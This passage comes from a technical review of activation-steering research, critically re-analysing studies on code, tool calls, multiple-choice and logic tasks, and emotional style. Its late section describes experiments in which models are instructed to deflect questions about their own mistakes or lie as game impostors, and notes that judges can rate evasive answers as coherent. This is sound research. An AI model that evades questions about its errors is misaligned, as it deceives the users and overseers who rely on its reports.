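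The edit works very well against renamed types but barely works against renamed variables. For renamed variables in TypeScript, it beat a random vector by three points on 539 programs, which could easily be luck. For renamed types, a vector from one language worked almost as well in the other, but when all kinds of change were mixed together, it corrected only about two thirds to three quarters as many errors as the language's own vector. Results were broadly similar on the 7-billion-parameter model, where the edit corrected 50% of errors in Python and 40% in TypeScript for the mixed changes.

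One vector corrected predictions of many different types, so it can't simply be pushing the model towards a particular answer. Lucchetti and Guha think it returns the model to the type-prediction task after odd names have diverted it. This is a good example of bringing out an existing ability, because the model had predicted all these types correctly before the code was changed. Fine-tuning the smaller model on the renamed-type examples worked about as well as the edit.

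However, the study tested the edit only on predictions the model had gotten wrong, so it did not measure how many correct predictions the edit would break in ordinary code. Even random vectors corrected 10% to 31% of the errors in the smaller model. The study also compared predicted labels with the original ones rather than running the programs.

*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also relies on transfer between programming languages. It steers code models with a single vector built from Python, whatever language they are writing in.

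### Choosing a language or a library

When a prompt names no language, code models usually write Python and use NumPy for numerical work. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) tried to change these defaults in CodeGemma 7B, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They computed difference-in-means vectors for five pairs of options, including Python and C++, PyTorch and TensorFlow, and NumPy and CuPy, and added them to the activations of every token at one layer.

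The vectors shifted all three models substantially towards the chosen option, and in CodeGemma they often determined the choice almost entirely. Many still had an effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the other option. The models were easier to steer towards common options than towards rare ones such as CuPy, perhaps because they had seen far less code that used the rare ones.

A judge model, Qwen3 32B, labelled each output by whether it matched the target language or library, not by whether the code worked. Rahman and colleagues chose the layer by counting matches on half of the prompts, so they could have picked a layer that often produced broken C++ over one that produced better C++ less often. In the one task where they varied the strength of the edit, stronger edits increased use of the target library but also produced more repetitive or unfinished code. For most people, naming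 the language in the prompt is easier and less risky. A later section covers edits for extracting data as JSON, which also concern the form of the output but are of interest mainly because they make the model less safe.

### Writing a correct program

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) ran the programs that their edited model wrote. The model was the pretrained Gemma 2 2B, and the problems came from MBPP, a set of about 1,000 short Python problems. Each problem has three tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all three.

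The edit adds the direction of one SAE feature at layer 16. The researchers compared how often each feature was active just before correct programs and just before incorrect ones, and kept the feature with the largest difference, 22 percentage points. They chose a strength of 29 to correct as many programs as possible.

In one example, the task was to count how often each character appears in a piece of text. The unedited model's program returned zero for every character, while the edited model's program counted them properly. Overall, though, the edit fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the right ones. Together with the model's pass rate of 29.9%, these percentages correspond to the following counts:

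| | Unedited model | Changed by the edit | Edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 116 | 17 broken | 110 |
| Incorrect programs | 272 | 11 fixed | 278 |
| Pass rate | 29.9% | | 28.4% |

The paired test from earlier gives a p-value of about 0.34 for 11 gains and 17 losses, so the net loss may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a net gain. Tahimic and Cheng report that the corrections are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but their test leaves out the broken programs.

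It also isn't clear that the corrections are evidence of a direction for correctness. In another experiment, the researchers changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write an unrelated feature into the residual stream. This fixed 5.5% of the wrong programs, slightly more than the edit did. The two changes may differ in size, but the result suggests that disturbing a model in any direction can occasionally fix a wrong program. The evidence is better that the chosen feature matters for writing code at all, because removing it in the same way broke 84% of the correct programs, while removing the unrelated feature broke 19%.

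Tahimic and Cheng suggest applying the edit only when another feature predicts an error. They report an F1 score of 0.821 for this detector, which combines the share of wrong programs it catches with the share of its alarms that are right. About 70% of the programs were wrong, so a detector that flagged every program would score 0.824. At the published rates, theirs would flag about 381 of the 388 programs, including all but three of the 116 correct ones, so it would hardly protect correct programs from the edit.

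The evidence on correctness is therefore very limited. It comes from one small model, one benchmark and fewer than 400 problems. The same feature also fixed 2.9% of the wrong programs from the instruction-tuned version, but that figure does not include the programs it broke. A five-question coding probe, discussed later with model size, is too small to change that assessment.

### Shorter reasoning on code questions

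Code-MMLU tests models with multiple-choice questions about programming and doesn't ask them to write programs. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used it with GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions) to compare ways of shortening a model's reasoning. The Steer2Edit method changes the model's weights, not its activations, but the comparisons include several activation-editing methods.

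For most methods, the researchers built vectors by contrasting the shortest 5% of answers to GSM8K's training problems with the longest 5%. They tested two reasoning-trained models, Qwen3 4B Thinking and OpenMath-Nemotron 7B. CAA, which added a vector at one layer, barely shortened the reasoning. Adding vectors throughout the model shortened it more, but mostly with a loss of accuracy.

Activation-steered compression, another activation edit, contrasts long solutions with concise rewrites of them. It sets the edit's strength with a formula that limits how much the next-token probabilities can change. In Qwen, it made essentially no difference to accuracy or length on any of the four tests. The average answer went from 6,675 to 6,715 tokens on MATH500 and from 4,324 to 4,349 on Code-MMLU. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a strength that was too low, which seems right, since VERS shortened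 another Qwen3 model's answers considerably.

Steer2Edit uses steering vectors to decide which parts of the model to change. For each attention head or feed-forward neuron with output weights W, it adds

ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ,

where v̂ is the steering vector for that layer, scaled to length one. The vector k̂ makes the change largest for inputs on which the component already writes strongly along v̂. The size and sign of the change depend on g, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the component's average output:

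λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρa, 0) / (ρ(1 − a)).

The settings ρ and a control how many components change and by how much. With ρ = 0.5 and a = 0.4, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = −0.35 gets λ = −0.5, and any component with g between −0.2 and 0.2 does not change.

Steer2Edit shortened Qwen's answers by 38% on MATH500 and 21% on Code-MMLU. One variant of the method, which chooses k̂ differently, kept the answers on these two tests close to their unedited length, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what the shortening cost:

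| Test | Variant: accuracy | Variant: tokens | Steer2Edit: accuracy | Steer2Edit: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.6% | 1,613 | 91.5% | 1,000 |
| MATH500 | 96.9% | 6,389 | 92.2% | 4,136 |
| GPQA | 67.5% | 8,780 | 44.4% | 5,299 |
| Code-MMLU | 93.9% | 4,622 | 87.6% | 3,433 |

The vectors came from school maths problems, where the shorter answers scored only two points lower. They scored six points lower on code questions and 23 points lower on science questions. Testing only on GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, would have missed most of this drop.

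A steady score on Code-MMLU's multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that a model can still write programs. When Sun and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 VL 7B towards refusing harmful requests, a strength of 1 cut accuracy from 86.1% to 62.7% on GSM8K but only from 65.5% to 62.1% on Code-MMLU. In Llama 2 70B, however, a strength of 1.5 lowered accuracy slightly more on Code-MMLU than on GSM8K.

### How often a model calls a tool

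A tool call is text that a model writes in a fixed format to request an action from the surrounding software, such as a web search. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) control how often a model makes tool calls. They rank a few thousand questions by the probability that the model's first token will open a tool call. Their steering vector is the difference between the mean activations for the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked questions, and they add it to every token at one layer.

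The unedited Qwen3 4B called a tool on 7% of questions when it had a search tool, a calculator and a Python tool available. An edit strength of −2 reduced this rate to zero, and a strength of 2 raised it to 82%. Over the same range, the rate rose from 0% to 100% in four other models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss families. With stronger edits, some of Qwen3 4B's calls were malformed (at a strength of 3), and Gemma and gpt-oss sometimes called tools that did not exist.

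Removing the direction raised Gemma's call rate from 37% to 90%, even though adding the same direction also makes calls more common. In normal use, activations usually have a negative component along this direction, and removal increases that component by setting it to zero. Someone who wants fewer calls should subtract the vector instead of removing its direction.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the edit improved answers as well as raising the call rate. They gave the models live web search and used the questions about the most obscure subjects in PopQA, a set of factual questions. Qwen3 4B answered 29% correctly without searching and 56% with the edit, at about 1.1 searches per question. The other models' accuracy rose from 18–34% to 44–52%. These gains are real, but they came on questions where memory often fails and a search is likely to help, and the edited models still got 44% to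 56% of the answers wrong. Adding a prompt that encouraged searching raised Qwen3 4B only from 56% to 58%.

These accuracy results cover only search, so they don't show whether extra calls to the calculator or Python tool would produce more correct answers. For models that reason before answering, the researchers had to skip the reasoning to reach the decision they were steering, so the method may need changes to suit agents that plan at length before acting.

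### Which tool a model calls

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steer a model's choice between tools. For a pair of tools, they compute a difference-in-means vector from two or three example requests for each tool. They add it once, at the last token of the prompt and, in the main experiment, at the last layer.

Across eight instruction-tuned models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this edit switched the call to the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of 210 pairs, while the unedited models named that tool in at most 1%. An edit to the prompt at the last layer can change only the first token of the answer, which limits this method. Four of the 15 tools had names starting with "get", and the edit could not determine which of them the model called. It could therefore succeed in at most 165 of the 210 pairs, or 79%, and the best models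 came close to that.

The edit worked less well on ToolBench, a set of real programming interfaces. It led to the right tool in 23% to 37% of pairs, even though the test requests had also been used to build the vectors. It usually led to the right subject area, such as finance, but not the right tool within it. It never switched between near-synonyms, such as sending an email and sending a message.

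Wu and colleagues count a switch as a success when the model writes the target tool's name, whether or not that tool suits the request. Some switches produced sensible calls, such as a web search for "weather in Tokyo" instead of a weather lookup. But when asked to translate "hello" into French, one edited model called a music player with "hello" as the song, and another edit made it call a calculator to do the translation. RealControlBench uses whole conversations, so it better tests whether such edits help an agent finish its work.

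## Commonsense questions, factual knowledge and formal logic

An edit has to do much less on a multiple-choice question than in maths or code, where one slip can spoil a long answer. It only has to move some probability from one short answer to another. If a model gives "no" a probability of 52% and "yes" 48%, raising the log odds of "yes" by 0.1 is enough to change its answer.

Multiple-choice gains are easy to get and hard to interpret, because an edit may have improved the model's reasoning or may simply favour one answer whatever the question. Suppose "yes" is correct for 70 questions out of 100, and the model guesses at random and so scores about 50%. An edit that makes it always answer "yes" raises the score to 70%. Reporting accuracy separately by correct answer would reveal this, because accuracy would rise from 50% to 100% on the "yes" questions and fall from 50% to zero on the others.

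*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) separates the two effects by changing which answer slot stands for which meaning. Across four models, CAA vectors taken just before the answer moved the probability margin by 0.218 towards the slot used to build them, but by only 0.017 towards the intended meaning. Vectors taken earlier, at the end of the scenario text, had a 98% smaller slot effect, but moved the margin only 0.007 towards the intended meaning. Activations just before the answer often make strong vectors (see section two), but in a multiple-choice test much of that strength may be a preference for a slot.

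An "unknown" option creates a similar problem. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose text doesn't settle the answer. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) points out that the bias score for these questions depends partly on how often the model picks an answer other than "unknown". If 50% of a model's responses name a person and the bias among those responses is 0.4, the score is 0.20. An edit that cuts that share to 25% halves the score, even if the remaining answers are just as biased.

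### AUSteer, which edits single numbers

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, change at most 100 individual numbers in a model's activations. Their method, AUSteer, relies on the fact that when a layer multiplies an activation x by a weight matrix W, the result is

Wx = Σ xᵢWᵢ,

where Wᵢ is the matrix's i-th column. Each number xᵢ therefore sets how much of one fixed direction the layer writes. AUSteer selects and edits these numbers as follows:

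1. Pair each question with its correct answer and with a wrong one, for up to 1,000 pairs.
2. For every xᵢ in the attention heads or feed-forward blocks, find the share of pairs in which it is higher with the correct answer (r₊) and the share in which it is lower (r₋).
3. Score each number by the larger share, and keep the k highest scorers in the whole model.
4. While the model runs, replace each chosen xᵢ with (1 + γ)xᵢ, where γ is αr₊ if r₊ is the larger share and −αr₋ otherwise.

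Counting pairs makes scores comparable between layers, even though activations grow with depth. If a number is higher with the correct answer in 900 of 1,000 pairs and α is 10, then γ = 9 and the edit multiplies the number by ten. The best strengths in the study ranged from 8 to 100, so AUSteer makes very large changes to the few numbers it edits.

The formula can also push a number in the wrong direction. Suppose a number averages −1 with correct answers and −2 with wrong ones. Because the average is higher with correct answers, γ is positive, but multiplying −1 by ten gives −10, well past the average for wrong answers. The overall gains suggest that such cases don't dominate, but adding a shift would avoid them.

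The table gives accuracy before and after editing on three tests. BoolQ has 3,270 yes-or-no questions, COPA has 500 questions about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect, and WinoGrande has 1,267 sentences with a gap and two ways to fill it. The results for the first three models come from editing feed-forward blocks.

| Model | BoolQ | COPA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 70.52 → 75.57 | 70.80 → 82.80 | 50.91 → 53.28 |
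| Gemma 2 9B | 86.64 → 87.25 | 77.40 → 97.60 | 67.25 → 70.88 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.43 → 88.20 | 89.00 → 90.80 | 63.61 → 67.25 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 86.82 → 88.69 | 93.40 → 97.80 | 65.98 → 67.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 4-bit | 89.54 → 90.67 | 98.60 → 99.20 | 78.14 → 79.95 |

Most gains in the two largest models are between one and two points. The two exceptions are on COPA, where Qwen3 30B-A3B's errors fell from 33 to 11 and Llama's fell from 7 to 4. On WinoGrande, Llama 2 7B rose from chance to slightly above it.

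Gemma 2 9B gained 20 points on COPA, which is too much for better commonsense to easily explain. Four other activation edits also raised its score, to between 88% and 92%. Since such different edits all helped, the unedited model probably had a simple problem, such as favoring one option or giving replies that failed the test's exact-match grading.

An analysis of BoolQ leaves the same doubt. Editing one number in one of Llama 2 7B's attention heads raised accuracy from 70.52% to 74.53%. On an example question whose answer is "yes", this edit made "yes" more probable and "no" less probable. Feng and colleagues interpret this as promoting the correct answer, but a general bias towards "yes" would have the same effect on that question. They also found that, as the edit gets stronger, each number pushes the output towards its own fixed distribution of words.

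The selection step could even favour numbers that encode a lean towards one answer. If "yes" is correct in 60% of the pairs, a number that is higher after "yes" than after "no" scores 0.6 without containing any information about the questions. AUSteer also selected mostly different numbers for each test. This may be because the tests need different skills, as Feng and colleagues believe, or because they use different answer words and formats.

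Which numbers are edited clearly matters. Averaged over these three tests and two sets of maths word problems, AUSteer raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by 5.8 points, while editing randomly chosen numbers raised it by 0.9. Editing more numbers lowered accuracy. Llama 2 7B scored 82.8% on COPA with fewer than 100 edited numbers, 77.2% with 200, and no better than the unedited model with 1,000. But these controls can't distinguish better reasoning from answer bias, because editing a number that favours "yes" would also raise accuracy more than editing a random one.

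Feng and colleagues tuned k and α separately for each task and do not state which questions they used for the full search. That omission probably matters little, because Llama 2 7B averaged 61.0% after a quick search on 100 validation questions, compared with 61.3% after the full search and 56.0% without editing. They also compared AUSteer only with other activation edits, and not with a better prompt or LoRA, which is a bigger omission.

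### JoLA, LoRA and LoReFT with 200 examples

Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, do compare activation edits with LoRA. Their own method, JoLA, learns which attention heads to edit at the same time as it learns the edits. If z is a head's output, the edited output is

z′ = (1 + g₁m) ⊙ z + g₂a,

where m rescales each entry of z, a is an added vector, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The gates g₁ and g₂ lie between 0 and 1, and a head with both gates at 0 keeps its original output. Training minimises

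task loss + λ × expected number of open gates,

so a gate tends to stay open only if it lowers the task loss enough to pay for itself. During training the gates are random, and afterwards each one stays fixed at its average value.

The table compares methods trained on 200 examples per task. The commonsense score averages eight multiple-choice tests, including BoolQ and WinoGrande. MMLU-Pro has ten-option exam questions in 14 subject groups. LoFIT is an earlier method that first chooses attention heads, then learns vectors for them.

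| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, commonsense | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | Qwen 2.5 7B, commonsense | Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 53.7 | 40.0 | 78.7 | 37.2 |
| LoRA | 66.6 | 42.1 | 78.3 | 46.2 |
| LoReFT | 66.0 | 40.9 | 72.7 | 47.7 |
| LoFIT | 56.2 | 27.8 | 69.9 | 43.1 |
| JoLA | 70.6 | 47.0 | 82.4 | 51.6 |

A LoRA with a well-tuned rank beat the earlier activation methods on nearly all tasks. Lai and colleagues conclude that it did so on all of them, but LoReFT beat it by 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro with Qwen. Every earlier activation method lowered Qwen's accuracy on commonsense tests by at least six points, so learning from 200 examples can easily damage a model that already does well.

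The size of JoLA's lead is less certain, because each baseline's score is an average over five settings. Someone who tuned LoReFT for one task would use its best setting, which might do much better than the average.

LoReFT dates from 2024, and its developers used the same collection of commonsense tests. In this later comparison, it came within a point of LoRA on the commonsense tests with Llama but did less well on maths, possibly because this version of LoReFT edits only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt. An answer letter can come right after the edit, whereas a calculation continues over many unedited tokens. On MMLU-Pro's maths questions, LoReFT raised Llama's score from 20% to 23% and Qwen's from 13% to 36%, while LoRA reached 31% and 40%, respectively.

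Some of the gains in the table probably come from answering in the right format. Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.0% on BoolQ before editing in this study, but Feng and colleagues measured 82.6% for the same unedited model. The most likely cause is a difference in prompts or grading. JoLA raised the 42.0% to 62.2%, still 20 points below the unedited model's score in the other study. The effect is even clearer in Llama 3.2 1B, whose WinoGrande score rose from 2.5% to 49.3%. Guessing between the two options gives 50%, so the model learned to give answers that the grader accepts but showed no sign of common sense.

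Qwen's commonsense results are better evidence for JoLA, since the model started at 78.7%. Its BoolQ score before editing was again suspiciously low, at 55.9%, but JoLA still raised its average on the other seven tests by about 2.5 points.

### Models that reason in hidden states

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without writing it down. They feed their last-layer activation back in as the next input instead of choosing a word, and repeat this several times before answering. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, edited these intermediate vectors in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model in two ways, called CoConut and CODI, with six intermediate vectors per question.

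One study tested five edits on three sets of maths problems and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need unstated intermediate steps, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. One of the edits uses a learned map to predict the activation after a written reasoning step, then turns the intermediate vector towards that prediction. Another turns an early vector towards a vector from the most similar training problem.

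Scores improved in all 120 combinations of edit, model, training method and test. Gains ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 points on maths and from 0.4 to 1.5 on StrategyQA, averaging 1.0 on each. This consistency is encouraging, because some scores would have fallen if the edits did nothing. But the study didn't include a random edit for comparison. Also, one of the five edits moves a vector to make the correct answer more likely, and the paper doesn't explain how the method gets that answer during a test.

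The settings came from a search on GSM8K with Qwen3 8B and stayed fixed for the other models and tests, which is good practice. However, the search accuracies, supposedly measured on validation questions, are identical to the same model's test scores, so the GSM8K gains for Qwen3 8B may be slightly inflated, though the StrategyQA gains don't have this problem.

These gains are also much smaller than the accuracy the models lost by reasoning this way. The CoConut version of Qwen3 8B scored 50.4% on GSM8K, and the best edit raised it to 52.2%. The ordinary Qwen3 8B scored 92.1% in the SPARK experiments described earlier. The intermediate vectors may matter too little for edits to help much, since removing all of them changed only 10.7% of the final answers.

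### Judging an argument by its form

The clearest trade-off in this area comes from an edit for syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, whether or not any of them is true. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give two examples that models tend to misjudge:

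- All things that have fins live in the desert, and dolphins have fins, so dolphins live in the desert. This is valid but unbelievable.
- All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers. This is invalid but believable.

People make the same mistake, which psychologists call the content effect. Maraia and colleagues tried to remove it by moving the model's activations towards those it would have if letters replaced the meaningful words, as in "All X need Y".

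They used 2,780 English syllogisms, each with a matching version that has letters in place of the terms. For each of five or six neighbouring layers, they trained a small neural network to predict a suitable "abstract" activation, â, from the activation at the end of an ordinary syllogism. Training moves the prediction towards the activation for a lettered syllogism of the same validity that the model judged correctly, and away from the activation for one of the opposite validity. The method doesn't need a lettered version at test time.

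The model then reads each syllogism twice. The first reading supplies the activation needed to compute â, and during the second the edit blends â into each token t:

h′ = (1 − αₜ)h + αₜâ.

The weight αₜ rises steadily from zero at the start of the syllogism to its maximum, α, at the last token. With α = 0.5, a token halfway through keeps 75% of its own activation and takes 25% from â. Unlike CAA, which only adds to the original activation, this edit also weakens it.

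Maraia and colleagues report a score that penalises the content effect:

accuracy × (1 − gap),

where the gap is the difference in accuracy between arguments on which logic and belief agree and those on which they conflict. A model with accuracies of 95% and 65% on two equal groups has an average of 80% and a gap of 0.30, so it scores 56%. The table compares the edit with a form of LoRA and with a prompt that tells the model to reason step by step and ignore whether the statements are realistic. The unedited scores average three splits of the data, and the other scores come from one of them.

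| Model | Unedited | Edited | LoRA | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.8 | 95.0 | 98.6 | 81.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 69.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2 | 94.8 | 88.1 | 34.3 |

Plain accuracy changed less than these scores suggest. For Qwen, it rose from roughly 81% to 96%, which is still a large gain. The edit did much better than the prompt, but the prompt had no training examples, while the edit and LoRA learned from many labelled syllogisms. When prompted, the models often wrote explanations that justified the believable verdict.

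The edit does more than remove distracting content. Qwen judged only 83% of the lettered syllogisms correctly, so if the edit had merely made ordinary syllogisms look like lettered ones, accuracy should have stayed near 83%. The accuracy above that level probably comes from training on labels, which teaches the small networks to separate valid arguments from invalid ones and pass the result to the model. In a related experiment, Maraia and colleagues trained one set of networks for valid arguments and another for invalid ones. When they used the true answer to choose between the sets, which effectively gave the model the answer, accuracy was close to 100% in six languages other than English.

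The networks may also have learned which specific forms are valid. The dataset contains only 24 logical forms, and the researchers balanced the splits by validity but mention no held-out forms. A network that recognised the forms could therefore do well on new wording without being able to judge arguments with a new form.

The networks trained only on English, but what they learned carried over to other languages. They raised the average score from 47.8% to 85.6% across French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese, and from 52.0% to 68.4% across Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Maraia and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to weaker representations of languages that are rare in training data.

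### Why the same edit harms factual knowledge

Maraia and colleagues then applied the edit to exam questions from a multilingual version of MMLU. As the edit's strength increased, scores fell sharply on factual subjects, such as geography, biology and world history, and less on abstract algebra and formal logic. The edit improved the models' judgment of syllogisms but not their scores on formal-logic exams.

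Suppressing content should help with formal logic and harm factual recall, because the knowledge that interferes with logic is also what factual questions test. A model that has learned that dolphins live in the sea is more likely to reject the valid argument about the desert, but it needs that fact in a biology exam. Weakening the activations that carry the fact will help with the syllogism and hurt in the exam, and tuning the strength of the edit can't fully remove this tradeoff.

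With α = 0.5 in the blending formula, each edited layer halves what remains of the last token's original activation, so only 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% is left after five layers. Earlier tokens keep more of their content, and attention can bring some of it back, so the loss isn't total. The edit replaces the original activation with a prediction about the form of an argument, which doesn't help the model recall facts such as the name of a capital city.

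Formal-logic questions depend more on form, which would explain their smaller losses. The losses could also be smaller because the networks learned only from syllogisms, so their predictions may suit logic questions better than any other subject. Or the models may have started with lower scores in logic and algebra, leaving less room to fall before they reached chance. Applying an equally strong blend towards an unrelated activation would help separate these explanations.

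The damage barely showed in the model's fluency. At the strengths that worked best on syllogisms, between about 0.4 and 0.6, perplexity on ordinary text rose by no more than 5%. Maraia and colleagues suggest switching the edit off for tasks that need factual knowledge. This is easy if a program sends the model only syllogisms. But in ordinary conversation, one question may need both logic and facts, and a single on-or-off setting for the whole question would sacrifice one of them.

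## Writing, style and open-ended answers

A story or a piece of advice has no single correct answer, so the apparent effect of an edit depends on what the reader looks for. Papers often don't distinguish between giving text a style or mood, keeping it coherent and on topic, and making the writing better. A condolence letter, for example, can be warm and grammatical without containing anything that would comfort anyone.

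| Result | Usual measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Style or mood | A classifier or judge model rates how strongly the target appears | An answer that is false or unhelpful |
| Coherence and relevance | A fluency scale, or similarity to the unedited answer | Text that reads well but is dull or wrong |
| Quality | Readers or a judge pick the better of two answers, or rate originality and usefulness | Why the winner won, which may only be its length |

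When Im and Li moved from multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones, they measured only how well each answer matched the target behaviour. GPT-4 scored the match from 1 to 10, and they compared the scores at editing strengths of 1 and −1. The mean difference again did best for most behaviours, but an edit could do best in this comparison while making the answers less useful.

*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026), which steers models towards eight emotions, also measures how similar the edited answer is to the unedited one. This helps to detect lost content but can't show an improvement, because the edited answer loses points for being different even when it is better.

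Two benchmarks come closer to measuring quality. In AlpacaEval, a judge model sees two answers to the same instruction and picks the better one. If the unedited model supplies the rival answers, a win rate of 50% means that the edit made no difference. A length-controlled version corrects for judges' preference for longer answers. MT-Bench consists of 80 conversations of several turns, and a judge marks the answers from 1 to 10. (Format rules are easier to score, since a program can check them, as in RealControlBench.)

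### Moods that readers notice

The evidence for style is good, and some of it comes from human readers. Konen and colleagues introduced "style vectors", which are differences in means computed from texts with style labels. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, later tested the method on people. Using about 54,000 Reddit comments labelled by emotion, they contrasted each target emotion with the average of the others. They added the resulting vectors at every layer of a Llama 3 8B variant, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each of 190 people read 48 answers to one prompt and rated them from 0 to 7 for six emotions and for comprehensibility. These are the average ratings for the emotion that each vector targeted:

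| Target emotion | Unedited | Strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Joy peaked earlier, at 4.63 with a strength of 0.30. Surprise didn't respond. A lack of examples can't be the reason, because the researchers had 5,839 comments for surprise and fewer than 900 each for disgust and fear.

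The texts became harder to understand as editing strength increased. Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, and they excluded strengths above 0.35 because pilot texts often became incoherent at those levels. Their figures apply only to editing all layers at once.

The automatic scores agreed with readers on some emotions but not others. When the target was anger, readers' anger ratings more than tripled. A standard emotion classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score passed 0.5, so someone relying on the classifier would have concluded that the anger vector mostly produced disgust.

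The experiment had no prompted condition, so it doesn't show whether a vector conveys emotion better than a prompt would. Text can also be comprehensible without being good.

### Three ways to push towards honesty or compassion

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested whether an edit can restore good behaviour without damaging the rest of the answer. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B harmful instructions. In the honesty test, they told the model to deflect questions about a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. In the compassion test, they told it to be dismissive towards people in distress.

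Their direction u, scaled to length one, comes from a classifier's weights. The classifier also supplies a boundary m between good and bad answers. A token whose value along the direction, ρ = u·h, is below m counts as misaligned. The three edits use this information differently:

- Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient (the fixed edit) adds the same vector to every token. A strength of 1 equals the gap between the average good and bad answers.
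- Steer-to-Target-Projection (the target edit) moves every token below m to one value, s = average for good answers + α × their standard deviation.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (the mirror edit) moves each token below m by 2α(m − ρ). With α = 1, the token lands as far above the boundary as it was below it.

Suppose bad answers average 2, good answers average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and m is 4. With strengths of 1, 2 and 1, the edits move three tokens as follows:

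| Value before | Fixed edit | Target edit | Mirror edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 3.9 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| 5.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The token at 3.9 matters most for side effects. It is just on the wrong side, and the mirror edit moves it only slightly, while the other two edits move it far.

A judge model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored honesty, compassion and coherence from 0 to 100. The table gives Llama's results at the strength and layer Herbster and colleagues chose for each edit. They required coherence to stay above 90% of its level under good instructions.

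| Edit | Honesty | MMLU with that edit | Compassion | MMLU with that edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Fixed | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

With good instructions and no edit, Llama scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion, so no edit fully undid the harmful instructions.

The fixed edit lowered scores on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and MMLU as its strength rose. With the compassion vector at the highest strengths, MMLU accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing. The target edit mostly preserved the three scores with the compassion vector but lowered all of them with the honesty vector. The mirror edit kept all three close to the unedited model's scores over the whole range of strengths.

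The mirror edit stayed within about 3 MMLU points because exam questions are neither honest nor dishonest, and on Llama the activations for such neutral text lie around or just below the honesty boundary. The target edit treats these activations as misaligned and moves them to s, which at the chosen strength of 36 was 36 standard deviations above the average for honest answers. The mirror edit multiplies their small shortfall, so the shift stays small. Qwen's results support this explanation. With the honesty vector, the target edit lowered Qwen's MMLU score by only about 0.6 points, so the large loss on Llama seems to depend on where that model's boundary falls.

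The mirror edit also had the smallest effect on Llama, so part of its advantage may come from being a weaker edit. A comparison at equal effect, as described earlier, would show whether it does. On Qwen, the mirror edit was clearly better for compassion, scoring 78 to the fixed edit's 71 and lowering MMLU by no more than about 2.5 points. But it was worse for honesty, scoring 54 to the fixed edit's 80.

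Much of the effect depended on editing the prompt as well as the answer. Editing only the tokens that Llama generated reduced honesty from 75 to 38 with the fixed edit and from 62 to 42 with the mirror edit. The edit probably weakens the harmful instructions as the model reads them. Methods that start editing after the prompt, such as CAA, will probably have a smaller effect.

The honesty vector also worked on other tasks. On MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, Llama's honesty rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the edit. In *Among Us*, a game in which impostors lie to the other players, applying the target edit to the impostors raised their opponents' win rate from 49% to 95%, and the mirror edit raised it to 80%. Herbster and colleagues attribute both increases to honesty, arguing that neither edit measurably reduces ability,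 but the target edit had lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points with the same vector. Its impostors may therefore also have played worse, which makes the mirror edit's result better evidence for the effect of honesty.

### How a judge can approve while answers get worse

A judge that scores answers for compassion or fluency may give a wrong answer a high score. In the honesty test, the unedited model's evasive answers scored 94 for coherence, and its honest ones scored 95.

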